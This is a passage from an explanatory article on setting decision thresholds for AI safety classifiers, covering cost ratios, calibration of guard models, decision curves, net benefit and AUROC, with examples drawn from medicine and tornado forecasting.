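Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give this formula with the benefits and costs of all four outcomes written out, and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. In the running example, the prevalence factor is 999. If r is 10, the company should flag a conversation only if its score is at least about 100 times as common among harmful conversations as among benign ones. If r is 100, the score needs to be only about 10 times as common.

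The formula separates how common the harm is in the traffic, which can be measured, from how bad the errors are, which is a judgment that measurement can't settle. Two people who want different thresholds can therefore check which of the two they disagree about.

Kaivanto and Steel use a tuberculosis test to show how much prevalence matters. They assume the test is fairly weak and apply a published estimate, that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, to three places.

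| | Prevalence | Likelihood ratio needed | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.1 | 40% | 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 96% | 78% |

The threshold probability is 1/401, or about 0.25%, in all three places. In Lusaka, the average person's probability of having the condition is well above that, so the test should come back positive unless the evidence clearly points to health. In the United States, the best cutoff for the same test misses most cases, because a lower one would produce too many false alarms for each extra case found. Kaivanto and Steel kept the cost ratio fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence, but real costs would differ between the three places.

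### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The p in the rule is the actual frequency of harm, which can differ from the classifier's score. If r is 100, the threshold is 0.0099. If 3% of the conversations that the classifier scores at 0.005 are harmful, a company that applies this threshold to the scores will let those conversations through when it should flag them. This error can occur even if the classifier ranks every conversation correctly.

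A default threshold of 0.5 is common, but it is right only if the scores are calibrated and r is 1. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six new commercial models that return a probability for a yes-or-no question. The services turn the probability into a decision at 0.50, and they noticed people using this default without checking it. In their example, a model scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 would catch all the failures with no false alarms, while 0.50 would miss them all. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated such classifiers reported accuracy, which also gives both kinds of error equal weight.

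Training on artificially balanced data also distorts scores. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), a post by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, warns that a classifier built on a 50/50 sample won't carry over to a population with a very different prevalence. In the running example with r = 10, scores perfectly calibrated to balanced data would need a threshold of 0.99, where the likelihood ratio reaches 100. Applying the formula directly to those scores would give a threshold of 0.09 and flag far too much.

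Recalibration uses a sample of labeled cases to replace each score with the frequency of harm that people find at that score. PAIR, a Google research group, names two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the log of each score's odds by a constant, T. When T is above 1, all scores move toward 0.5. For example, when T is 2, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.031.

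Temperature scaling never moves a score across the default threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't change accuracy there, and a team that looks only at accuracy may think it pointless. At a threshold of 1%, however, the same correction can move a conversation from ignored to flagged.

A company can also skip recalibration and search labeled data for the threshold with the lowest total cost. Elkan suggests this for classifiers whose scores are too extreme but in the right order. Flores and colleagues report that this search amounts to recalibrating the model and then applying the formula. Recalibration is more useful when one score triggers several actions, because the company can then calculate every threshold from costs without a new search. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with a bank setting a loan cutoff, and adds that calibration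 doesn't guarantee a useful model. For example, a classifier that gives every conversation in the running example a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to distinguish any two conversations.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine open safety classifiers on 12 public datasets. These classifiers are language models that answer in words, so Liu and colleagues took the probabilities of answers such as "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They grouped the predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0%, and they treat anything above 10% as poor.

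All nine classifiers had an average calibration error above 10%. The averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on users' prompts, and from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project on models' responses. The classifiers were usually overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The error also depended heavily on the data. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On prompts written as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but a calibration error of 35%, so a high F1 doesn't show that a classifier's scores can be used as probabilities.

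Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores. For temperature scaling, they chose T on one small dataset and used it on all the others. This reduced the average error on responses for eight of the nine classifiers, by at most about three percentage points, and increased it for MD-Judge. Another method, contextual calibration, uses an empty input to measure the classifier's bias toward one answer and then corrects for it. This method needs no labels. It reduced the error on prompts for five of six classifiers but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. None of the methods brought any classifier's average error below 10%.

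A company that recalibrates on labeled conversations from its own traffic should do better than this, since Liu and colleagues mostly applied a correction fitted on one kind of data to another. But their measure averages over all predictions, on test sets where harm is common, so it reveals little about the accuracy of scores near 1%, where a company with a cost ratio of 100 would set its threshold. To check those scores, reviewers would have to label about 1,000 conversations near the threshold to find ten harmful ones, if 1% are harmful. At a threshold of 0.01%, they would have to label about 100,000.

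Some error in the scores will remain. When a company knows roughly how large it could be, Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 5%, and a conversation has a score of 4% that could be wrong by seven points in either direction. If the true probability is 0, flagging is worse than not flagging by one false alarm. If it is 11%, not flagging is worse by an expected 0.11 × 19 − 0.89, or 1.2 false alarms. Flagging is therefore the safer choice, even though the score is below 5%. This happens because a probability can't be below 0, so the score could be too low by seven points but too high by only four. The effect disappears when the threshold is far from both 0 and 1 compared with the possible error.

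### Capping one error instead

A company that can't state a cost ratio can set a ceiling on one error rate and minimize the other. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that a cutoff on the likelihood ratio gives the highest recall for a given false alarm rate. Using a cost ratio leads to the same kind of threshold. Swets and colleagues describe a ceiling as suitable when someone can state that a false alarm rate of, say, 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

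A ceiling still implies a cost ratio, which the signal detection formula reveals when it is solved for r:

implied r = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) / likelihood ratio at the ceiling

Kaivanto and Steel use this reasoning to examine the convention in science of accepting a 5% rate of false positives. They consider a good test, in which the average scores of the two groups are two standard deviations apart, and a poor one, in which they are 0.2 apart. At a 5% false alarm rate the likelihood ratios are 3.63 and 1.36, which imply these cost ratios:

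| Prevalence | Implied r, good test | Implied r, poor test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 27 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 275 | 735 |

A company that applies one 5% ceiling to all its categories of harm therefore treats a miss as far worse when the category is rare, and worse still when the classifier is weak, even though neither affects how bad the harm is.

Even the two operating points in the running example put limits on r. The narrow setting is better than flagging nothing only if r is above 0.8, and better than the wide setting only if r is below 27. A company that picks the narrow setting because of a 0.05% ceiling on false alarms is therefore acting as if r were between 0.8 and 27. That is too low if the harm is help with a pathogen, because one miss would be far worse than 27 false alarms.

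A ceiling can still be the better policy. A company may have promised its customers that it will block no more than one legitimate request in a thousand, and minimizing total cost could break that promise whenever harm became more common. People who can't agree on how much weight to give a missed suicide threat may agree that the classifier has to catch at least 95% of such threats. A ceiling on false alarms is also easy to check, because it needs no calibrated probabilities and benign conversations are plentiful. When harm is rare, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags gives a rough upper limit on the false alarm rate, even without labels.

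The company should leave a margin, because a threshold that only just meets the ceiling on test data will exceed it on new data about half the time. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, it would need to see no false alarms in about 6,000 benign conversations. Strict limits on both kinds of error may also be impossible to meet. Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall for an automated alert, and only three of their six models had a threshold that achieved both.

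Limited staff also cap how many conversations can be reviewed, so the threshold has to be set where the classifier flags only as many as reviewers can read. The cost ratio still shows whether the team is the right size. If r is 100 and reviewers only have time for conversations with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, the company is leaving many conversations unread that are well above the 1% threshold, and more reviewers may be worth the money.

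### When costs differ from case to case

So far, B has been the same for every harmful case and C has been the same for every benign case. Elkan gives a credit card example where both depend on the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. B is therefore the amount plus $20, and C is $20 plus 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%. The threshold is 15% for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment.

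Harmful conversations also differ in severity, which, as Google warns its developers, a probability of harm leaves out. Suppose a classifier looks for insults, with a cost ratio of 10, and for attack planning, with a cost ratio of 1,000. If a conversation can't be both, the company should flag it when the expected gain is at least the expected loss:

10 × P(insult) + 1,000 × P(attack) ≥ 1 − P(insult) − P(attack)

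One conversation has an 8% chance of being an insult and no chance of being about an attack. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.92, so the company should not flag it. Another has a 1.8% chance of being an insult and a 0.2% chance of being about an attack. The left side is 2.18 and the right side is 0.98, so the company should flag it, although its total probability of harm is only 2%.

No single threshold on the total probability gives the right decision in both cases. If 99% of harmful conversations are insults, the average cost ratio is about 20 and the threshold is 4.8%. The company would then flag the probable insult but not the possible attack.

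Separate thresholds for each category, 9.1% for insults and 0.1% for attacks, would handle both of these conversations correctly. But they can miss a conversation whose combined risk justifies flagging it. For example, a conversation with a 5% chance of being an insult and a 0.05% chance of being about an attack is below both thresholds, but it is worth flagging because the left side of the formula (1.0) is greater than the right side (0.95).

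The loss from a false alarm also varies. A refusal harms a nurse asking about an overdose much more than someone who is idly curious, so the nurse's question should have a higher threshold. In practice, the company has to estimate these costs. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on this problem, in which a model has to learn both the probability and the cost for each new case. For a safety classifier, the cost estimates are likely to be less reliable than the probability estimates, because reviewers can label thousands of conversations as harmful or benign but rarely find out what a harmful one led to.

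## Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit scores one setting of a classifier at one cost ratio. A decision curve shows how that score changes over a range of ratios, so people who disagree about the ratio can check whether their disagreement affects which setting is best. If one setting scores highest at every ratio that anyone in the company finds reasonable, they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

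Net benefit counts the harmful cases flagged, subtracts the false alarms divided by r, and spreads the result over all N cases screened:

net benefit = (TP − FP / r) / N

The same quantity in terms of rates is:

net benefit = recall × prevalence − false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) / r

Medical papers usually replace 1/r with the odds at the threshold probability, which are equal to it.

### From tornado forecasts to biopsies

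The formula goes back to an argument about tornado forecasts. In 1884 John Finley, a US Army weather forecaster, published the results of 2,803 forecasts, about 97% of which were correct. But tornadoes were so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time. Of the 100 tornadoes Finley forecast, 28 occurred.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied the same year with two better measures. The first is recall minus the false alarm rate. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, gives Finley a score of 52% on this measure and notes that for rare events the measure is close to recall alone. The second assigns a profit to each correct warning and a loss to each false one, then divides the total by the number of forecasts. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019) show in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable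 treatment positioning* that dividing this average by the profit gives net benefit, with r equal to profit divided by loss. Finley's 28 correct and 72 false warnings have a positive net benefit only if r is above 72/28, or about 2.6. His warnings were therefore worth following for a farmer willing to make three needless trips to the cellar to be there for one real tornado.

Doctors can rarely quantify the benefits and harms of a treatment. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) instead started from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. That probability implies how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment, so the method needs only a model's predictions and the patients' outcomes.

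Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, explain this with a prostate biopsy. Suppose a man would have the biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. To draw the curve, a researcher then follows these steps:

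1. Choose a threshold probability, such as 20%.
2. Count as positive every patient whose predicted probability is at or above it.
3. Count the true and false positives.
4. Calculate net benefit, using the cost ratio that the same threshold implies.
5. Repeat for other thresholds and plot the results.
6. Do the same for any competing models and for a policy of treating everyone.

Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero, because no one with the disease is treated and no one is treated unnecessarily. The threshold determines both who counts as positive and how heavily each false positive counts against the net benefit.

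The 2008 paper used data on 740 men who had a biopsy because of a raised blood marker, 192 of whom had cancer. At a 20% threshold, biopsying all of them has a net benefit of (192 − 548/4) / 740, or 0.074. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person, so biopsying everyone is as good as finding 7.4 cancers per 100 men with no unneeded biopsies. Using a statistical model to select men for biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%.

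A test with one fixed cutoff also has a decision curve, and its crossing points are easy to calculate by hand. In an example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016), 25 of 100 men have aggressive cancer, and a new marker flags 22 of them along with 50 of the other 75. Compared with biopsying everyone, using the marker misses three cancers and avoids 25 biopsies. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, the net benefit per 100 men is 16.4 for the marker and 16.7 for biopsying everyone. If it is four times as bad, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3.

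Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that using a model is better than treating no one when the model's precision is above the threshold probability. Using it is better than treating everyone when the share of sick people among those it classifies as negative is below that threshold.

Decision curves are now routine in medicine, where nearly 2,000 abstracts a year mention them, but none seems to have been published for a content moderation classifier or an AI guardrail. The closest work is general machine learning research, such as Flores and colleagues' proof that net benefit is a rescaled measure of how far a classifier falls short of a perfect one. Without published examples, nobody has shown that the method improves decisions about safety classifiers. But the formula uses only recall, the false alarm rate, prevalence and a cost ratio,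 none of which is specific to medicine.

### The two settings compared with no classifier

In the running example, flagging everything would catch all 1,000 harmful conversations per million and raise 999,000 false alarms. With the first section's counts for the two settings, net benefit per million conversations is:

- narrow: 600 − 500/r
- wide: 950 − 9,990/r
- flag all: 1,000 − 999,000/r
- flag none: 0

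| Cost ratio r | Threshold probability | Narrow | Wide | Flag all | Flag none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 500 | −1,048 | −198,800 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 550 | −49 | −98,900 | 0 |
| 27 | 3.6% | 581 | 580 | −36,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 595 | 850 | −8,990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 600 | 940 | 1 | 0 |

At r = 100, the wide setting has the same net benefit as a classifier that catches 850 harmful conversations per million with no false alarms. For the narrow setting, the equivalent classifier catches 595. The two settings have equal net benefit at a threshold probability of about 3.6%, which corresponds to the break-even cost ratio of 27 from the first section. Net benefit always ranks settings in the same order as the cost totals used there.

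The last column shows that when r is below about 10.5, the wide setting is worse than having no classifier, although it catches 95% of harmful conversations. This follows from Hoessly's rule, because the wide setting's precision is 8.7%, which equals the threshold probability at a cost ratio of 10.5. A company that compared only the two settings at r = 10 would correctly choose narrow, but it wouldn't notice that the wide setting did net harm.

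Established models can fail this comparison too. Vickers and colleagues (2016) describe a study of models that predict heart disease in the United Kingdom. The Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold, so doctors using it at that threshold would have done at least as well by treating nobody. A newer model built on data from British patients was useful.

Flagging everything has a higher net benefit than flagging nothing when the threshold probability is below the prevalence, which here means when r is above 999. It has a higher net benefit than the wide setting only when r is above about 19,800, because 50 of the 989,060 conversations that the wide setting does not flag are harmful, or about one in 19,800.

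Like precision, net benefit has to be calculated with the real prevalence. On a balanced test set, the wide setting would have the higher net benefit at any cost ratio above 0.03.

A full decision curve would also move the classifier's threshold along with r, which works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) notes that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would make the model less useful without changing how it ranks patients. The nine safety classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested were all poorly calibrated, so a decision curve drawn from their raw scores could make a usable classifier look useless.

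### Fixing the range of thresholds

A decision curve can cover every threshold from 0 to 100%, so researchers can easily find some range where their model looks good. The usual safeguard is to decide which thresholds are reasonable before calculating anything.

The 2016 paper shows how a urologist might choose a range of thresholds by ruling out unreasonable ones, without having to find the single correct one. He wouldn't want to do more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, so his own threshold is about 10%, though he can imagine more aggressive colleagues going down to 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. Some older patients might want a risk of 15% before agreeing to a biopsy, but he can't imagine many refusing at 20%, so his range is 5% to 20%.

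The choice of threshold range is still a judgment. The 2008 paper used 10% to 40% for any prostate cancer, and a later paper from the same group used 5% to 25% for aggressive cancer. A researcher who chose between such ranges after the analysis could sometimes change the conclusion.

For a safety classifier, the equivalent question is how many users the company would be willing to wrongly refuse, suspend or report in order to act on one harmful conversation. If the staff agree that this number, r, is between 50 and 500, the wide setting is best over the whole range, and the company can adopt it without further argument. If they agree only that r is between 5 and 50, the curves for the two settings cross within the range, at 27, and the staff have to decide whether r is above or below that.

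A group whose members prefer different thresholds could average over their views. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) weights each threshold by how many decision-makers prefer it. This gives a single best option, but a manager whose cost ratio is far from the average may still be right to object to it.

### Subtracting the cost of the classifier

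Vickers and Elkin's method can also include the cost of running the classifier, which medical papers call "test harm". The investigator assumes the test is perfect and asks how many people it would be worth testing to find one true case. If the answer is 30 MRI scans per aggressive cancer, the harm of each scan is 1/30 of the benefit of finding one cancer, and the investigator subtracts 0.033 from the net benefit at every threshold.

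Running a safety classifier on a million conversations might cost $1,000 in computing time. If acting on one harmful conversation is worth $100 to the company, the running cost equals the value of acting on ten, and the wide setting's net benefit at r = 100 falls from 850 to 840. If acting on one is worth only $1, the running cost equals the value of acting on all 1,000 harmful conversations in the million, so even a perfect classifier would not be worth running.

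The subtraction doesn't affect the choice between the two settings, since both use the same classifier. It matters when a company compares a large classifier with a small one, or with no classifier.

### Uncertainty

Net benefit estimated from a sample could be wrong by chance, and statisticians disagree about how to handle this. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, argue that people should choose the option with the highest estimated net benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant. Their example is someone who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One has got passengers there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the person has to take one of the buses and should choose the first because it has the better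 record.

They also use a made-up study of 600 men to show that requiring statistical significance would keep doctors biopsying everyone, which is probably the worse policy, while researchers gathered more data. At a 10% threshold, a well-calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.167, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to avoiding nine unneeded biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers, but it narrowly fails a conventional significance test. Researchers would need four or five times as many men to show it reliably at that threshold, and at a 5% threshold even 250,000 wouldn't be enough.

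Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, don't take a side, but they note that replacing an established practice too early can cause losses that can't be recovered, so someone who worries about this may want more evidence before switching. Their software combines the data with prior assumptions about prevalence, recall and the false alarm rate. It reports the probability that a model is better than both treating everyone and treating no one, the probability that it is the best option available, and the net benefit one can expect to lose by deciding on the current data.

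A more common way to show uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data and recalculates net benefit each time. Rárosi and colleagues used it for a model that helps choose a breast cancer patient's position during radiotherapy. With 138 patients, the 95% interval for net benefit was 0.564 to 0.573 at a 10% threshold but 0.000 to 0.333 at a 90% threshold, where each false positive cancels nine true positives.

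The bootstrap can also make an estimate look too certain. Cruz and Korthauer tested a model on 500 heart attack patients, 36 of whom had the outcome it predicted. Near the highest risk the model gave anyone, hardly any patients were left to resample, so the bootstrap interval shrank to zero width, while Cruz and Korthauer's own intervals stayed wide.

For a safety classifier with a high cost ratio, most of the uncertainty comes from having few harmful examples. If a company measured the narrow setting's recall as 60% on 50 harmful conversations, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. At r = 100, net benefit could then be anywhere from about 460 to 730 per million. The bus argument applies if the company has to pick a setting today. But if it can label another few hundred conversations within a week, waiting may do less harm than a poor choice that lasts a year.

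Testing a model on the data used to build it biases the results, and confidence intervals don't show this bias. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often correct for it in other measures but forget to correct the decision curve. A company that uses labeled conversations to tune its classifier or threshold should compute net benefit on a separate set of conversations.

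### Common misreadings

A decision curve can't be used to choose the threshold. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that the data behind the curve contain predictions and outcomes but nothing about how bad an unneeded treatment is. The threshold has to be based on that harm. Once it is set, the curve shows how well each policy does.

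Net benefit values can be compared within a row of the table above, or along a vertical line on a graph, but not across rows. The narrow setting makes the same errors at r = 5 and r = 1,000. Its net benefit still rises from 500 to 600, only because each false alarm counts for less.

Published papers still make the mistake of using a decision curve to choose the threshold. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* defines a model's optimal operating threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. Decision curves usually fall from left to right, so this rule tends to produce very low thresholds regardless of how much a false alarm harms the patient. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports an optimum at a threshold of about 0.5 and concludes that the model helps most at the default setting. But a threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing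 a metastasis is no worse than a false alarm, and a decision curve can't show whether that is true.

Kerr and colleagues describe another version of the mistake, picking the thresholds where the gap between the model and the default policies is widest. *Seven Common Errors* gives an example in which a cancer model looks useful at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors typically biopsy at around 10%, where the model does worse than biopsying everyone, so the right conclusion is not to use it. Some investigators would still report that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities".

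Decision curves confuse enough people to count against the method. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who had found hardly anyone able to explain the curves, and speakers who showed one and then admitted they didn't understand it. They suggest labeling the axes "benefit" and "preference". A company with only a few settings to compare may be better off with a table with one row for each cost ratio.

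Using one curve for people with different cost ratios can also mislead. Kerr and colleagues construct two models whose curves are nearly identical for a population that combines two groups. The appropriate threshold is 40% in one group and 60% in the other. The first model has a higher net benefit than the second in the first group (0.202 versus 0.143) but a lower one in the second group (0.140 versus 0.191). A company that treats minors and adults differently should draw a separate curve for each, using only that group's conversations.

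### Rare harms

Net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, because a perfect classifier catches every harmful case and nothing else. In the running example the maximum is 0.001. At r = 100 the wide setting scores 0.00085 and the narrow one 0.000595, a difference too small to see on an ordinary graph. *Seven Common Errors* recommends starting the vertical axis at about −0.01 to avoid empty space, but here that would still leave ten times as much room below zero as above it.

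Stating the results per million conversations solves part of the problem. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by prevalence, which gives what they call standardized net benefit, with a maximum of 100%. At r = 100, the wide setting scores 85%, which is as good as catching 85% of harmful conversations with no false alarms, and the narrow setting scores 59.5%. The horizontal axis also needs adjusting, because every cost ratio above 100 falls within its first 1%. A logarithmic scale for r spreads these values out.

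Standardizing net benefit makes it easier to compare classifiers for harms with different prevalences, but it hides how many harmful cases there are. A standardized score of 85% could mean 850 harmful conversations per million or 8.5, so a company deciding where to spend money needs the unstandardized figure.

### Limited reviewers and the value of acting

The formula adds up cases as if acting on one had no effect on the others. This is reasonable for an automatic refusal, but not when there are too few reviewers to read every flagged conversation. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 flagged conversations out of each million screened. The wide setting flags 10,940. If the reviewers read a random 5,000 of these, they find about 434 harmful conversations, fewer than the 600 they would find by reading everything the narrow setting flags. Yet at r = 100 the wide setting has a much higher net benefit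 in the table. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would avoid this problem, but would still leave many flagged conversations unread.

*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which concerns alerts for palliative care, deals with limited staff by setting the threshold according to how many alerts they want to receive, then values the outcomes separately. The company can likewise set its threshold by its reviewers' capacity and still weigh the resulting catches and false alarms by its own cost ratio, as net benefit does. It can't read the result off a standard decision curve, because each threshold on that curve implies a particular cost ratio.

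Net benefit also takes the value of acting as given, counting every harmful case flagged as one full unit. Vickers and colleagues reply in the 2019 guide that the threshold already reflects how well a treatment works, as it does in the previous section's formula for partial prevention. Their reply holds if the company knows how effective its intervention is and the effect is about the same for everyone. The company still has to estimate that effect, which is easy to forget when looking at a decision curve.

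The company would also discover some harms without the classifier. The palliative care study accounted for patients who would get appropriate care without an alert, which lowered its estimate of the model's value. If the company would have learned of 300 of the wide setting's 950 harmful conversations in time anyway, the classifier adds only 650. At r = 100, its net benefit falls from 850 to 550, and it is better than no classifier only when r is above about 15.

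### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots the expected cost of errors, so that lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with one type of it, the Brier curve. Both set the classifier's threshold from the cost ratio and trust its scores as probabilities. If L is the loss on the Brier curve and t is the threshold probability, then:

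net benefit = prevalence − L / (2 × (1 − t))

At any single threshold, the classifier with the lowest loss therefore has the highest net benefit, so it makes no difference which curve a company uses.

Decision curves and Brier curves differ when you compare or add up results across thresholds. A decision curve values each harmful case caught at 1 and varies only the cost of a false alarm. A Brier curve keeps the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm at 2. At a 1% threshold, a miss costs 1.98 and a false alarm 0.02, and at 50% each costs 1. The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score, whose usefulness for clinical decisions is disputed.

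Millard and colleagues find that neither set of costs is right in general. In the previous section's example, switching a harmful user to a weaker model gains 50, and suspending the account gains another 100. A net benefit of 500 harmful users per million is therefore worth 25,000 at the switching threshold and 50,000 at the suspension threshold, but a decision curve would show both as 500. A company that uses one classifier for both actions has to convert the results into a common unit before adding them, whichever curve it draws.

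The curves also have different zero points: doing nothing on a decision curve, and making no mistakes on a cost curve. The first suits a company deciding whether to run a classifier at all. Millard and colleagues think the second is more natural when software takes over a task that people already do well, such as selecting research articles for a review.

They suggest borrowing a line from cost curves that shows the highest net benefit any threshold on the classifier's scores could achieve at each cost ratio. The gap between this line and the ordinary decision curve is the net benefit the classifier loses through poor calibration. In their simulated example, recalibration alone would greatly increase net benefit at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6.

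This line may be the most useful version for safety classifiers because it requires only recall and the false alarm rate at each threshold tested, not trustworthy probabilities. With the running example's two settings and the options of flagging everything or nothing, the line follows "flag none" up to r = 0.8, the narrow setting up to 27, the wide setting up to about 19,800, and "flag all" after that. The line is somewhat optimistic if a company uses the same data to find the best thresholds and to measure how well they do, so the company should check its chosen setting on fresh conversations.

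## Measures that cover many thresholds, and recall at a fixed false alarm rate

People often compare classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. A vendor doesn't know its customers' cost ratios, and a researcher testing a new training method may have no customers. Both want a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The most popular is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

### Areas under curves

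A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for a classifier that scores every harmful conversation above every benign one, and 0.5 for one that scores at random. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives several interpretations of AUROC, including the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, and the average recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, the scores don't have to be calibrated, and everyone who calculates it from the same data gets the same answer.

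A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flags that are correct, against recall as a team lowers the threshold to catch more harm. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on prevalence. Random scores give an area of about 0.5 on a balanced test set and about 0.001 on the traffic in the running example.

Suppose the company in that example is offered a rival classifier and compares it with the current one at three false alarm rates. Straight lines join the known points on each ROC curve.

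| | Company's classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 0.05% false alarm rate | 60% | 20% |
| Recall at 1% | 95% | 70% |
| Recall at 5% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Precision-recall area, company's traffic | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Precision-recall area, balanced test set | 0.971 | 0.976 |

The rival has the higher AUROC because its curve is higher at false alarm rates above about 4%, which make up most of the horizontal axis. False alarm rates below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the company would wrongly flag 49,950 conversations per million to catch fewer than 1,000 harmful ones. By net benefit, the company's classifier is better at every cost ratio from 0.8 to about 890. The area under the precision-recall curve is also higher for the company's classifier on the company's traffic, but it is higher for the rival on a balanced test set.

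Curves often cross. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, where only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every threshold. He expects curves to cross whenever developers improve a classifier in small steps, because they keep comparing versions whose curves are nearly the same.

### How AUROC weights cost ratios

Hand's main objection to AUROC applies even when the curves don't cross. If nobody knows the cost ratio, a sensible approach is to give each plausible ratio a weight, work out the classifier's loss at the best threshold for each ratio, and average the losses. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that come from the classifier's own scores. For calibrated scores:

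AUROC = 1 − average loss / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

The loss at a threshold probability t is t times the share of all cases that are false alarms, plus (1 − t) times the share that are missed harms. The average uses each conversation's score in turn as t. If 5% of conversations have a score of 0.01, then 5% of the weight goes to the matching cost ratio of 99, at which a missed harm counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

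In the running example, the company's classifier leaves 98.9% of conversations unflagged even at the wide setting, and about one in 19,800 of those is harmful. A cost ratio of about 19,800 therefore gets 98.9% of the weight in its AUROC. A ratio of 27 gets 1%, and a ratio of 0.8 gets 0.1%. Averaging the losses with these weights gives exactly the 0.973 in the table. For the rival, 94.9% of the weight goes to a cost ratio of about 190,000. Comparing the two AUROCs therefore means comparing the classifiers at different cost ratios, with nearly all the weight on ratios far higher than most companies would choose.

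The severity of a missed harm doesn't depend on which classifier missed it, but Hand argues that AUROC in effect weights misses differently for different classifiers. He likens comparing classifiers by AUROC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters, then comparing the numbers.

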